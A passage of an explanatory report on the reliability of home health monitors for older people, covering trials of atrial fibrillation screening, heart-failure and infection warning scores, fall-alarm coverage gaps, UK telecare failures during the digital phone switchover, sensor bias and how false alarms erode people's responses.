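EQUAL was too small to show whether the extra diagnoses prevented strokes. There was one stroke in the watch group and none in the other. Heartline, an American trial with more than 34,000 older adults, is large enough to provide more evidence. TCTMD reported that its results were due at the ACC's annual meeting in March 2026. A paper published the following month (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial recruited participants but doesn't report their outcomes. The trial's registry record, which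 Syfrah (2020) reproduces with later updates, lists time to an AF diagnosis in insurance claims as one of two primary outcomes. A good result on that measure would show, as EQUAL did, that watches find AF sooner, but not that they prevent strokes.

UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) describes a newer American trial with a similar aim. This randomised trial compares two home blood pressure monitors, one of which also checks for AF, to see whether people with high blood pressure are diagnosed with AF sooner when their monitor checks for it.

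### Why finding more AF may prevent few strokes

The Danish LOOP trial, published in 2021, shows that a large rise in AF diagnoses may not bring a similarly large fall in strokes. It randomised 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter received an implanted monitor, which is far more sensitive than a watch, and doctors recommended anticoagulants if it recorded AF lasting six minutes or more. The trial followed participants for a median of more than five years.

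| Per 1,000 people | Implanted monitor | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosed with AF** | 318 | 122 | 196 more |
| **Started anticoagulants** | 296 | 131 | 165 more |
| **Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body** | 45 | 56 | 11 fewer |
| **Major bleeding** | 43 | 35 | 9 more |

The differences in strokes and bleeding could both be due to chance. The 95% interval for strokes and other clots runs from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase, so LOOP does not rule out a benefit from screening. Even if screening caused the 11 fewer strokes, doctors made about 18 extra diagnoses for each stroke prevented.

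Many of those extra diagnoses may be overdiagnoses, meaning that the condition is real but would never have harmed the person. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosis comes from a correct reading. It can also do more harm, because it can lead to years of treatment, while a false alarm ends when someone checks it. Doctors can't identify overdiagnosis in any one patient. If someone takes anticoagulants and never has a stroke, nobody can tell whether they needed the drug.

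Shorter screening has not given a clearer answer. In a trial described by the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) (2024), older adults who wore a heart monitor for two weeks had about 50% more AF diagnoses than the comparison group but no fewer strokes. The trial stopped early because of the pandemic, so it could have missed a benefit. The AMALFI trial randomised 5,040 British patients with an average age of 78 and posted 14-day patches to some of them. According to ACC's *AMALFI* (2025), it found modest increases in AF diagnoses and anticoagulant use. Sweden's STROKESTOP trial, which invited people aged 75 and 76 to take short ECGs for two weeks, found a small benefit. After almost seven years, the invited group had 4% fewer strokes, other clots, serious bleeds and deaths combined, a result of borderline statistical significance.

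Supporters of screening reply that these trials included many people with little to gain. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on EQUAL, argues that early detection is not overdiagnosis if treatment meaningfully reduces the person's risk. Doctors estimate the risk of stroke with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, previous stroke, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, other vascular disease and being female. They usually recommend anticoagulants when the yearly risk reaches about 2%, which corresponds to a score of 2 in men or 3 in women. Everyone in EQUAL scored at least this high.

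However, the standard comes mainly from people whose AF showed up in ordinary care, and brief episodes found by a device seem to be less dangerous. The ARTESiA trial, published in 2023, covered 4,012 people whose implanted devices had recorded AF lasting six minutes to 24 hours. Among those on aspirin, only 1.24% a year had a stroke or other clot, although their average score was nearly 4. The anticoagulant apixaban cut this to 0.78%, but it raised major bleeding from 0.94% to 1.71% a year among people taking their assigned drug.

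A later analysis of ARTESiA is the best evidence for targeting people at high risk. Among people with a stroke risk score above 4, apixaban prevented about 13 strokes or other clots per 1,000 people a year and caused about seven major bleeds. Among those who scored below 4, it prevented about one and caused about three. The median score in EQUAL was 3, which means many people whose watches detect AF may resemble the group with little to gain from apixaban.

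Age makes targeting harder still. ACC's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may offer the best balance between preventing strokes and causing bleeds. Yet the score gives more points from age 75, so the people at highest risk of stroke are often also the most likely to bleed. A reasonable service would offer watches to people who would accept anticoagulants if they had AF, confirm every case with an ECG, and consider how long the episodes last before starting treatment. Uhe also suspects that longer episodes matter more, and notes that no data yet show that closer heart rhythm monitoring reduces repeat strokes.

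### Scores that warn of heart failure

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. People often go into hospital when breathing becomes difficult, but subtler signs may appear weeks earlier, such as faster, shallower breathing, a higher pulse at night and less movement. No single sign is reliable, because a cold can speed up breathing and bad weather can keep someone indoors. Multi-sensor scores therefore combine several signs.

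HeartLogic works only in people who already have a suitable implanted defibrillator, a device that can correct dangerous heart rhythms. The implant measures heart sounds, breathing, heart rate and activity. It also measures how easily a weak electric current crosses the chest, because fluid collecting there lets the current pass more easily. Software compares these measurements with the person's earlier readings and combines them into a daily index, which has a standard alarm threshold of 16.

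The MultiSENSE study (2017) developed the HeartLogic index in 500 patients and tested it in another 400. Patients and their doctors did not see the index, so a correct warning could not prompt treatment that prevented the episode and made the warning look false. In the test group, HeartLogic detected 70% of episodes of worsening heart failure, a median of 34 days ahead. It also raised 1.47 alarms per patient-year that no such episode explained.

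A clinic with 100 patients would receive 147 unexplained alarms a year, or nearly three a week, if each patient had one about every eight months. If those patients had 16 episodes of worsening heart failure a year, the index would detect about 11, and only 7% of its alarms would be correct. Some of the unexplained alarms may reflect fluid build-up that cleared without treatment, but the clinic would still have to investigate them.

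LINK-HF (2020) tested a similar idea with a chest patch that anyone could wear. It followed 100 American veterans for up to three months after they left hospital. Software learned how each person's heart rate, breathing and movement normally fitted together, then raised an alarm when the combination was unusual. For example, a heart rate of 100 would be normal while climbing stairs but suspicious while sitting. The system detected 76–88% of heart failure admissions, a median of 6.5 days ahead, with a specificity of 85%.

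The patch is about as sensitive as HeartLogic but gives much less notice. If the software made one decision a day, a specificity of 85% would mean about 55 false warnings a year for each patient. Almost all the participants were men, and the software learned their normal patterns just after a hospital stay, which is a poor time to set a baseline.

A warning that comes a week or a month ahead leaves time to increase a dose of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, but it helps only if that treatment prevents admissions. In MANAGE-HF (2022), doctors could see and act on HeartLogic alarms for 200 patients. Admissions for heart failure were 67% lower than in the year before the study. But the trial had no comparison group, and many patients joined because they had recently been in hospital. People tend to do better after an unusually bad year, even without a new treatment.

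### Learning a person's routine at home

Infections can cause sudden confusion in people with dementia, who may be unable to describe pain or a fever. Two British projects, TIHM and its successor Minder, put motion sensors, door sensors and sleep mats in patients' homes to pick up early signs of infection, such as extra bathroom trips, restless nights and faster breathing.

The software first learns what is normal for the home. Suppose a woman goes to the bathroom twice a night on average, and her visits vary at random around that number. She would make six or more visits on about one night in 60 even when well, so a rule that raised an alarm at six visits would produce about six false alarms a year. Waiting for a second unusual night would remove most of these but delay a real warning. A weekend guest could also set off the alarm, because a motion sensor cannot distinguish her from a visitor.

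Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, tested such a system on 27,828 days of data from 117 people with dementia. The most useful signs were bathroom visits, breathing rate at night and the number of earlier infections. For people whose data had not been used in training, sensitivity was 65.3% and specificity 70.9%. When the team sorted the scores into risk bands, sensitivity rose to 74.7% and specificity to 87.9%.

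Infections are uncommon on any given day, so most alarms would still be wrong. Suppose 20 people in a group of 1,000 have a urinary infection. The basic version would flag 13 of them and 285 people without an infection, so about 4% of its alarms would be right. With risk bands, it would flag 15 of the infected people and about 119 others, so about 11% would be right. An alarm that unreliable doesn't justify antibiotics, though it may justify a phone call.

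Staff in these projects used the alarms roughly that way. A monitoring team phoned the person or their carer to ask about symptoms and rule out harmless explanations. If an infection still seemed possible, the team arranged a urine test or contacted the family doctor.

Urine tests can also mislead. Many older people carry bacteria in the bladder without being ill, so a positive test after an alarm may appear to confirm an infection that is not there. The study would then count the alarm as correct, and the person would get unnecessary antibiotics. Studies are also likely to miss infections that no one suspects, because staff rarely test people who seem well. A fair study would test some people on days without an alarm and require symptoms as well as bacteria before counting an infection.

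More detailed monitoring of routines depends on recognising each activity correctly. Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2025), in *RARR*, used vibration sensors to recognise walking, showering and taking or refilling medicines in a simulated flat. They adjusted the software with recordings from one participant and tested it on three others, for whom accuracy was 75%, 67% and 50%. At that accuracy, the software could easily raise an alarm about a missed tablet because it had failed to recognise someone taking it. The researchers also note that day-to-day behaviour varies more in people with cognitive impairment, which makes a real change harder to distinguish from an ordinary bad day.

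### A questionnaire that predicts emergency visits

Home-care aides already see many frail people every week and may notice a change that sensors miss. With the French system PRESAGE CARE, they use a phone app to answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each client's tiredness, pain, eating, falls, mood and similar matters. Software then estimates the client's risk of an emergency department visit in the next 7 to 14 days and alerts a nurse if it is high. Havreng-Théry, Fouchard and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System*, report a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 86% from earlier work.

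In the system's own study, aides at a home-care centre in Brittany recorded 792 visits to 60 people with an average age of 85, and 15 of those visits (1.9%) preceded a hospital admission. At that rate, 19 of every 1,000 visits would come before an admission. At its published accuracy, the system would flag 16 of those 19 and about 137 of the other 981, so about 10% of the visits it flagged would precede an admission (its positive predictive value).

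In practice, the system raised fewer alarms than this. It flagged 66 visits, or 8%, and 11 of those preceded an admission, so 17% of the alarms were right. But it caught only 11 of the 15 admissions, or 73%, with a 95% interval of 45–92%. An earlier study of 206 people produced 405 alarms from 2,656 visits, or 15%, as the published accuracy would predict. The Brittany version may have had a higher threshold, or its clients may have been healthier. Either way, the published 83% and 86% do not describe how the system behaved in Brittany.

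This study also shows how acting on warnings can inflate the count of false alarms. Nurses or doctors intervened after 21 of the alarms, and only one admission followed. Of the 45 alarms that led to no intervention, 10 (22%) were followed by an admission. (The article's text gives this as 10 out of 11, but its table shows 10 out of 45.) If the 21 had faced the same risk, about five admissions would have followed. The interventions might therefore have prevented four admissions, and those four correct warnings would be counted as false alarms.

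The gap has other possible explanations. Staff chose which alarms to act on, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and with so few admissions the gap could be due to chance. It is safer to compare everyone who used the system with a matched group who did not. Ten of the 60 people in the PRESAGE group had an emergency admission during the year, compared with 15 of 60 in the other group, but this difference could also be due to chance.

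An alarm that signals a 10–17% chance of admission is still useful if the response is inexpensive, such as a phone call from a nurse, but it would not justify sending an ambulance. A nurse who phones after each alarm would make six to ten calls for every admission predicted.

### High blood pressure and what silence means

Apple's high blood pressure notifications, introduced in September 2025, miss most cases by design. The watch looks for patterns in the pulse signal over 30 days that tend to accompany high blood pressure, and suggests checking with a cuff if it finds them. It does not measure blood pressure itself. Apple's validation study found a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%.

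Low sensitivity is a defensible choice here. High blood pressure causes damage over years, so people have other chances to discover it, and unnecessary notifications to millions of wearers would send many healthy people to clinics. Suppose 45 of every 100 older wearers without a diagnosis have high blood pressure. About 23 would receive a notification, and 19 of those notifications would be correct. The positive predictive value would be 81%. This is far higher than for any of the infection or heart-failure warnings, mostly because high blood pressure is so common.

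But 77 people would receive no notification, and 26 of them would have high blood pressure. Getting no notification therefore lowers a person's chance of having high blood pressure only from 45% to 34%. Someone who gives up yearly checks because the watch has sent no notification would be worse off than without the watch.

The table shows how much the absence of a warning should reassure someone. The urinary infection figures are for the basic version of the software and the invented group in which 2% are infected. The PRESAGE CARE figures come from the visits in Brittany.

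| Warning | Risk before monitoring | Risk when the monitor is silent | Share of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple, high blood pressure** | 45% | 34% | 59% |
| **Capstick and colleagues, urinary infection** | 2% | 1% | 35% |
| **PRESAGE CARE, hospital admission** | 1.9% | 0.6% | 27% |

A low risk when no alarm has sounded can be misleading if the event is rare. In Brittany, more than 99% of visits without an alarm were not followed by an admission, but the same was true of 98% of all visits. A maker that advertises only the first figure makes its monitor look more useful than it is, because the figure is high mainly because admissions are rare.

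Makers can reduce this danger by wording the display precisely. "No irregular rhythm found in 9 hours of readings" is accurate, whereas a green tick beside the word "heart" wrongly suggests that the person has had a heart check-up. According to guidance on the Apple Watch reported by ACC (2025), a continuous ECG monitor is "strongly advised" when patients and clinicians need to know about a problem in real time. The watch cannot detect a heart attack, so someone with chest pain should call for help whatever it shows.

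## Emergencies missed because the system was not working or not worn

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor was able to raise one. Studies usually measure a detector's sensitivity on falls that happened while the device was switched on and in range. This sensitivity is therefore an upper limit on the share of emergencies that get help, because it leaves out falls that happen when the device can't detect them, such as while a watch is charging.

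### From sensitivity to help at the door

End-to-end sensitivity is the share of all emergencies, including those outside the monitor's reach, that bring help in time. For a worn fall detector, it is the product of four shares:

share of falls while wearing it × share of those with a working connection × share of those detected × share of those answered

If these are 70%, 98%, 80% and 95%, help follows 52% of falls, even though the maker can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 80%. The table shows the effect of improving one figure while the rest stay the same.

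| Change | Falls that bring help |
|---|---|
| **None** | 52% |
| **Detector catches 90% instead of 80%** | 59% |
| **Detector catches every fall** | 65% |
| **People are wearing it for 90% of falls instead of 70%** | 67% |

In this example, getting people to wear the device more would help more than a perfect detector.

The first figure has to be a share of falls, which can be very different from a share of hours. Someone who takes a pendant off only for a daily 20-minute shower wears it 98.6% of the time. If one in ten of their falls happens in the shower, they are wearing it for only 90% of their falls.

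Averages across a group can mislead in the same way. Suppose half the clients always wear their device and the other half wear it 40% of the time, so the average is 70%. If the second half have three-quarters of the falls, perhaps because dementia makes them forgetful and unsteady, clients will be wearing the device during only 55% of falls. End-to-end sensitivity drops from 52% to 41%.

The Neo sound detector in the Australian trial alerted a caregiver after only 4 of 22 events (18%), counting those that happened while it was disconnected. Some residents in the other 18 events may not have needed help, so 18% probably understates the detector's performance, but it is far below the 75% sensitivity that the study reported.

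### When older people take their alarms off

*Personal emergency alarms* (De San Miguel, Lewin and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Australians, average age 83, for a year after they bought a push-button alarm. Most (89%) said they wore it always or most of the time indoors, but 32% never wore it in the shower and 22% never wore it in bed. Those who left it off forgot, worried that water would break it, or feared setting it off in their sleep.

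Actual use was probably lower, because people reported their own habits and the results leave out nine buyers who switched groups during the year by giving up their alarms.

Wearing an alarm does not guarantee using it, as Fleming and Brayne also found in Cambridge. The Australian buyers had 83 emergencies and pressed the button in 27. In another 25, somebody was already there to help. Three people spent an hour or more on the floor, and all three were wearing their alarm:

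- A woman who was drifting in and out of consciousness forgot that she had it on. She reached a phone after three hours.
- A man chose to wait until he could get up by himself, which took two hours.
- A woman who fell while trying to hit a cockroach with her slipper did not want an ambulance. She crawled to the phone to ring a neighbour, unaware that the alarm service could have called the neighbour for her.

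An automatic detector might have helped the first woman most, because the other two could have cancelled its alarm. A clearer explanation of who would come might have helped the third woman more.

A watch can't monitor its owner while it is charging. An owner who charges it during an eight-hour night is unmonitored for a third of the day, including any trip to the bathroom in the dark. Charging it for an hour in the evening, while sitting in a chair, leaves a gap of only 4% of the day, at a time when a fall is less likely. A study's minimum wear time also needs checking against the device's purpose. The EQUAL trial's minimum of 12 hours a day may be enough to find an irregular heartbeat that keeps coming back, but a fall detector worn for 12 hours leaves half the day uncovered.

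### Room sensors have gaps too

Residents don't have to remember to wear a room sensor, but they can still unplug it. Lee and colleagues installed vibration sensors in the home of a woman with dementia, who unplugged and removed all of them within a week. In the second home they studied, where another woman with dementia lived, only one of ten sensors showed signs of tampering, and it had been in plain sight on a counter.

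A sensor placed where nobody will disturb it may pick up only a weak signal. In the second home, the woman's son chose positions for five of the sensors, and a language model suggested positions for the other five. Nobody disturbed the son's sensors, but they picked up the weakest signals. The sensors in the model's positions picked up stronger signals, but they included the one on the counter. One home is too little evidence to recommend either method.

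Even an untouched sensor has blind spots, such as the floor behind the bed in the thermal-camera test by Junca and Junca. Sensors in the home also miss emergencies that happen outdoors or in rooms without a sensor. Other people and pets can hide an emergency as well as cause false alarms. If a monitor raises an alarm after hours without movement, a cat walking past the sensor can keep restarting the timer while its owner lies on the floor. Some motion sensors avoid this by ignoring small or low sources of heat, but they may also ignore a person who is crawling.

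Using a watch and room sensors together can fill many of the gaps in each. If the watch covers 70% of falls and the sensors cover 75%, together they cover 92.5%, provided that their gaps are unrelated. The gaps are related if, for example, both devices send alarms through the same broadband router, because a loose plug can then stop both alarms.

### Alarms that sound but nobody notices

People with diabetes already rely on phone apps to warn them when their blood sugar is dangerously high or low. The readings come from a continuous glucose monitor, which measures sugar through a sensor under the skin. In February 2025 the US medical device regulator, FDA (2025), warned that some users had either not received these alarms or not heard them. The American Hospital Association, AHA (2025), notes that users thought they had set the alarms up correctly, and that some of the failures may have contributed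 to serious harm, including death.

The FDA lists several ordinary causes of missed phone alarms. "Do not disturb" modes can block an alarm, and a phone may put an app into "deep sleep" if nobody has opened it for a while. Connecting wireless earphones or a car stereo can change the alarm's volume or stop it from playing. An update to the phone's operating system can change the settings or stop the app from working properly.

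The notice covers diabetes devices and gives no failure rate, but the same phone features affect any monitor that alerts a relative through an app. A daughter who switches on "do not disturb" at bedtime could miss an alarm about her father's fall at 3am, even though the monitor would record the alarm as raised on time.

Watch wearers can also lose protection because of a mistake during set-up. Apple turns on fall detection automatically if the birth date entered for the watch shows that the owner is 55 or older. If a 50-year-old son sets up his mother's watch with his own birth date, it will monitor for falls only during workouts unless he changes the setting.

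The FDA advises people to turn off automatic system updates until the maker confirms that its app works with the new version, and to check their alarm settings at least once a month. Delaying updates can leave some security flaws unfixed for longer. It would be safer for makers to test new versions before release and warn users about any problem, and the FDA says it is working with them to do this.

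Dedicated hardware can fail as well. In 2025 the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom recalled some of its handheld receivers because a faulty speaker could stop alarms from sounding. A receiver with this fault may still show normal readings on its screen, so the owner has no reason to suspect a problem.

Hearing loss can also cause a person to miss an alarm. Age usually affects high-pitched hearing first, so a shrill beep that sounds loud to the installer may be inaudible to the user. A lower tone or a vibrating pad under the pillow may work better. The only way to be sure is to try the alarm in the user's bedroom, with their hearing aids out.

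### When the phone line changes

As the UK replaces its analogue phone network, some alarms have failed even though the devices themselves work. An estimated 1.8 million people there use telecare, meaning pendants and home sensors that call a monitoring centre. Older units send alarms as audible tones designed for analogue lines. Hamblin and Whitfield (2025) explain in *On hold* that digital lines can distort or lose these tones, and they cite reported failure rates of 2.3% to 11% of calls. In Falkirk, Scotland, 1,200 telecare calls in one month either failed to reach the monitoring centre or had poor sound.

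If 11% of calls failed instead of 2%, end-to-end sensitivity in the earlier example would drop from 52% to 47%. Some households would fare worse than this average, because a disconnected alarm misses every emergency until someone repairs it.

Two Virgin Media O2 customers died in 2023 after their pendant alarms had stopped working. According to Hamblin and Whitfield, one had been without a working alarm for six to eight days and the other for four to six days. Nobody has formally linked either death to the failed alarms, and the company said it had no reason to believe that the switchover contributed.

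Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator, later fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failures between August 2022 and December 2023 (Ofcom, 2025). The company had not properly recorded which customers used telecare. It also disconnected telecare customers who did not respond to its messages about the switch, leaving thousands with alarms that could not reach a monitoring centre. Those customers probably included many who were ill or confused, so the company may have cut off some of the people who needed an alarm most. According to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*, the exact number of people affected and how long they went without protection are still not public.

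Phone companies often don't know who has telecare, and telecare services often don't know when a client's line will change. *Digital switchover*, Partners in Care and Health's spring 2025 survey of English councils, found that 19 of 42 councils could not say what share of their telecare users they had matched with a phone company. Thirteen of 63 councils had upgraded fewer than half of their alarms, or none. Only about 42% of the councils responsible for social care replied, and the rest may be further behind.

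Phone companies have since added safeguards. Openreach (2025), which runs much of the UK's phone network, reports that its engineers moved more than a thousand telecare users to digital lines in a pilot. *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone* (Jackson, 2026) describes Ofcom's concern that BT staff could wrongly record whether a customer had telecare and that repairs after a failed switch could be slow. BT agreed to better checks before and after each move, with the last changes due by the end of November 2026.

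The old phone network is due to close on 31 January 2027. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026) reported in early November that about a million lines had yet to switch, though not all of them serve an alarm. Phone companies accept in the UK government's *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026) that they will never manage to contact every customer before the switch. Newly bought alarms may also be unreliable, as Which? found firms still selling models that will not work reliably on digital lines.

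**Power cuts are a separate risk.** An analogue line carries its own electricity, so a corded phone works during a power cut, but a digital line stops when the router loses power. Ofcom requires phone companies to offer at least one hour of backup, free to people who depend on their landline, but the rule covers only calls to the emergency services, not to monitoring centres. The standard for telecare alarms specifies 24 hours of backup, which is of little use if the alarm sends its calls through a router with only one hour. In 2021, Storms Arwen and Barra left more than a million people without power, some for days.

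The UK government's charter commits phone companies to work towards backup that lasts longer than an hour. An alarm with its own battery and SIM card does not depend on a router, but it needs a good mobile signal. Of the 63 councils in the survey, 46 used alarms that relied at least partly on mobile networks. Some older alarms may stop working when the 2G network closes.

### Sensors that miss more in some people

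Even when a monitor is worn, charged and connected, it can be less reliable for some groups. A pulse oximeter, the finger clip that measures blood oxygen, shines red and infrared light through the skin and calculates the oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device may read too high on darker skin.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oxygen readings from finger clips with blood samples from American hospital patients. When the clip showed a fairly normal 92–96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

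This kind of error can delay alarms as well as prevent them. The Copenhagen rules raise an alarm after ten minutes at 88% or below, but only after an hour at 89–92%. If a clip reads three points too high, a true level of 86% appears as 89%, and the alarm comes 50 minutes late. A true level of 90% appears as 93% and raises no alarm.

Comparing readings with the person's own baseline corrects only a constant error. The clip's error tends to grow as oxygen falls, so the clip may still understate a serious drop.

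An overall sensitivity figure can hide such a gap. If a monitor detects 85% of emergencies in nine-tenths of its users and 50% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 81.5%. Buyers should ask for results by skin tone where a sensor uses light, and by walking ability where it measures movement. They should also ask how many real events each group had, because a percentage based on four falls is very imprecise.

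### Performance that slips after installation

A monitor that worked on the first day may become less sensitive as the person or the home changes, a problem known as drift. Someone who starts using a walking frame may sink to the floor more slowly when their legs give way, and a detector designed to detect hard impacts may miss the fall. Someone who starts taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, may no longer reach the 111 beats a minute that would trigger the Copenhagen heart-rate alarm, even with a serious infection.

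Changes in the room can also cause a system to miss emergencies. A new armchair can block a radar's view of the floor. In a heatwave, the walls may be nearly as warm as a clothed person, so the person shows up more faintly on a thermal sensor at a time when heat puts older people in danger. Software updates can also make detection worse without anyone visiting the home. Successive versions of Gemini recognised fewer and fewer staged falls.

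Drift is hard to spot by counting detected falls, because most homes have too few. A service can instead compare each home's recent data with data from its first few weeks. Useful measures include how many hours someone is in view, how many movements pass the first filter and the scores the detector usually gives them. The service should visit if any of these changes suddenly.

An unusually long gap between false alarms can also be a sign that the sensor has stopped working. If a home averages one false alarm every ten days, at random times, the chance of none in 60 days is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. The household may welcome the quiet, but someone should check the sensor.

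When Lee and colleagues installed their sensors, they had residents perform a list of everyday activities to confirm that each one produced a clear signal. Repeating this check after a hospital stay, a change of walking aid or a furniture delivery would reveal many problems before someone falls.

### How to find out that a monitor has gone silent

**Heartbeat signals** are short messages that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. They are unrelated to the wearer's pulse. The receiving computer must raise a warning when the messages stop, because a device without power cannot report its own failure. Lee and colleagues' system sends such status reports from each home, including whether its storage is filling up.

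A fault that can begin at any time goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between checks. With one fault a year, a monthly check leaves the person unprotected for about 15 days, or 4% of the year, plus the time needed for repairs. A daily check cuts the 15 days to half a day. There should also be a short delay before anyone responds to a missed heartbeat, the regular signal a device sends to show it is working. If 1,000 homes each lose their connection for a few minutes once a week, responding immediately would mean 143 warnings a day.

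**Scheduled test alarms** check things that a heartbeat cannot, such as whether the speaker works and whether the emergency contact's number is still correct. Similarly, Ofcom (2026) says that a simulated emergency call can show that a network is able to start a call, but only a real test call shows that it reaches the call centre with the right location. Not every phone company makes real test calls regularly.

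A test of a home monitor should start at the sensor or button and end when the right person answers. Citizens Advice's *Check your personal alarm will work after the landline switch off* recommends testing telecare when the phone line changes. A monthly test would also catch later faults and let the user practise pressing the button and speaking to the centre.

**Coverage logs** record when a wearable device was charged, connected and on the wrist, or when a room sensor had a clear view. They should report day, night and bathroom coverage separately, since a monthly average of 67% could mean that the person wears the device all day but never during eight hours in bed. They should also count every day since installation, including those after the person stops using the device.

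Comparing alarms with other records is the best way to find emergencies that the monitor missed. De San Miguel and colleagues gave people a calendar for noting emergencies, phoned them every month and checked hospital records. A service could do the same and look for an alarm at the time of each event.

Suppose it learns of 40 falls this way, and the monitor brought help for 24 of them. End-to-end sensitivity is then about 60%. If the monitor also brought help for another 36 falls that do not appear in the other records, making 60 in all, the service can estimate how many falls there really were:

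60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two sources together contain 76 different falls, so about 24 are missing from both. The calculation assumes that a fall's chance of appearing in one source does not depend on whether it appears in the other. But hard falls are more likely to appear in both, which makes the monitor seem more sensitive than it is. Ambulance records also add bias, because the monitor may have called the ambulance. These records are useful for finding falls the monitor missed, but diaries and phone calls give a fairer estimate of its sensitivity.

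Staff should then find out why each of the 16 emergencies was missed. If nine people were not wearing the device, two had no connection, the detector failed to recognise four falls and one alarm went unanswered, a waterproof strap and a daytime charging routine would probably help more than new software.

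## How older people, families and carers react to false alarms

An alarm brings help only if someone acts on it, and people decide whether to act partly from how earlier alarms turned out. At home, most alarms are false, so this experience can lead people to doubt real ones. It can also lead them to trust a monitor that detects nothing, because emergencies are rare and silence is usually correct. For example, if someone falls on one day a year, a monitor that has stopped working is correctly silent on the other 364.

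### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied this effect by warning volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock. The warnings came in three stages, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective behaviour as separate reactions. At home, too, a daughter may feel no fear at her tenth false alarm but still phone her father.

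*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The rest answered all of them or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

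Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. Suppose a quarter of alarms are real and someone answers a quarter of them at random. They will miss three-quarters of the emergencies and make the right decision only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Answering every alarm is the only way to catch every emergency that the monitor detects.

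### Why being able to check an alarm matters

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that repeated this kind of test with a wider range of reliability. In total, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while a warning system inspected containers. The system showed a red light for containers it classed as bad and a green light for those it classed as good. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. After a practice round, the researchers told everyone exactly how often the system was right and wrong.

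In the first experiment, the students could not check a red light before deciding whether to respond. They responded to about 16% of the lights by the second round when 10% were correct, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were correct.

Most of the students, 35 of 56 (63%), used an all-or-nothing approach, although the averages look like probability matching. Bliss and colleagues found this approach in only 10% of participants. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and three answered almost all. The study therefore replicated the link between reliability and response, but not the finding that nearly everyone uses probability matching. For a monitoring service, this means that an average response rate may not show that a few relatives have stopped answering altogether.

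The later experiments let students check each alarm against other data, at the cost of time for their other work.

| Experiment | Students | Response when only 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|
| **No way to check** | 56 | Ignored most alarms |
| **Checking took about 8 seconds** | 80 | Checked nearly every alarm |
| **Checking took about 14 seconds** | 60 | Checking was still the most common response |
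| **Checking possible, with an extra task to do** | 60 | Ignored most alarms |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check the alarms, and partly returned when they were busier. The students were also more willing to act needlessly than to miss something, even though both mistakes lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were real, many acted without checking, which made them wrong one time in ten. Ignoring every alarm when only 10% were real would have carried the same chance of error, but most checked instead.

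A son who can phone his mother and hear her answer is in much the same position as the students who could check an alarm. If she does not pick up and he lives two hours away, he is closer to the students who could not check. The comparison is imperfect because a long drive is a far bigger burden than 14 seconds at a screen, and home alarms can be much less reliable than any in these experiments. In the 15,500-hour fall-sensor study described earlier, only 1.6% of alarms were real.

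Evidence from real work also suggests that being able to check an alarm protects against the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the warning sounded because they were already watching the aircraft, whereas a relative who receives a text message cannot see whether the older person has fallen.

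### Compliance and reliance

In theory, false alarms should make people less likely to act when the alarm sounds (compliance), while missed events should make them feel less safe when it is silent (reliance).

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no warning system, one had a perfect system, one had a system that gave 32 false alarms along with 40 true ones, and one had a system that missed 32 of 40 faults.

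False alarms made the students slower to respond to real faults. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect system. Students whose system missed faults took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not slow their response to alarms.

But false alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the system when it was silent. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone system steered worse than those with the perfect one, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. Overall, students with the false-alarm-prone system detected faults less accurately than those with no warning system. A monitor that raises too many false alarms could therefore be worse than no monitor for a carer who has other things to do.

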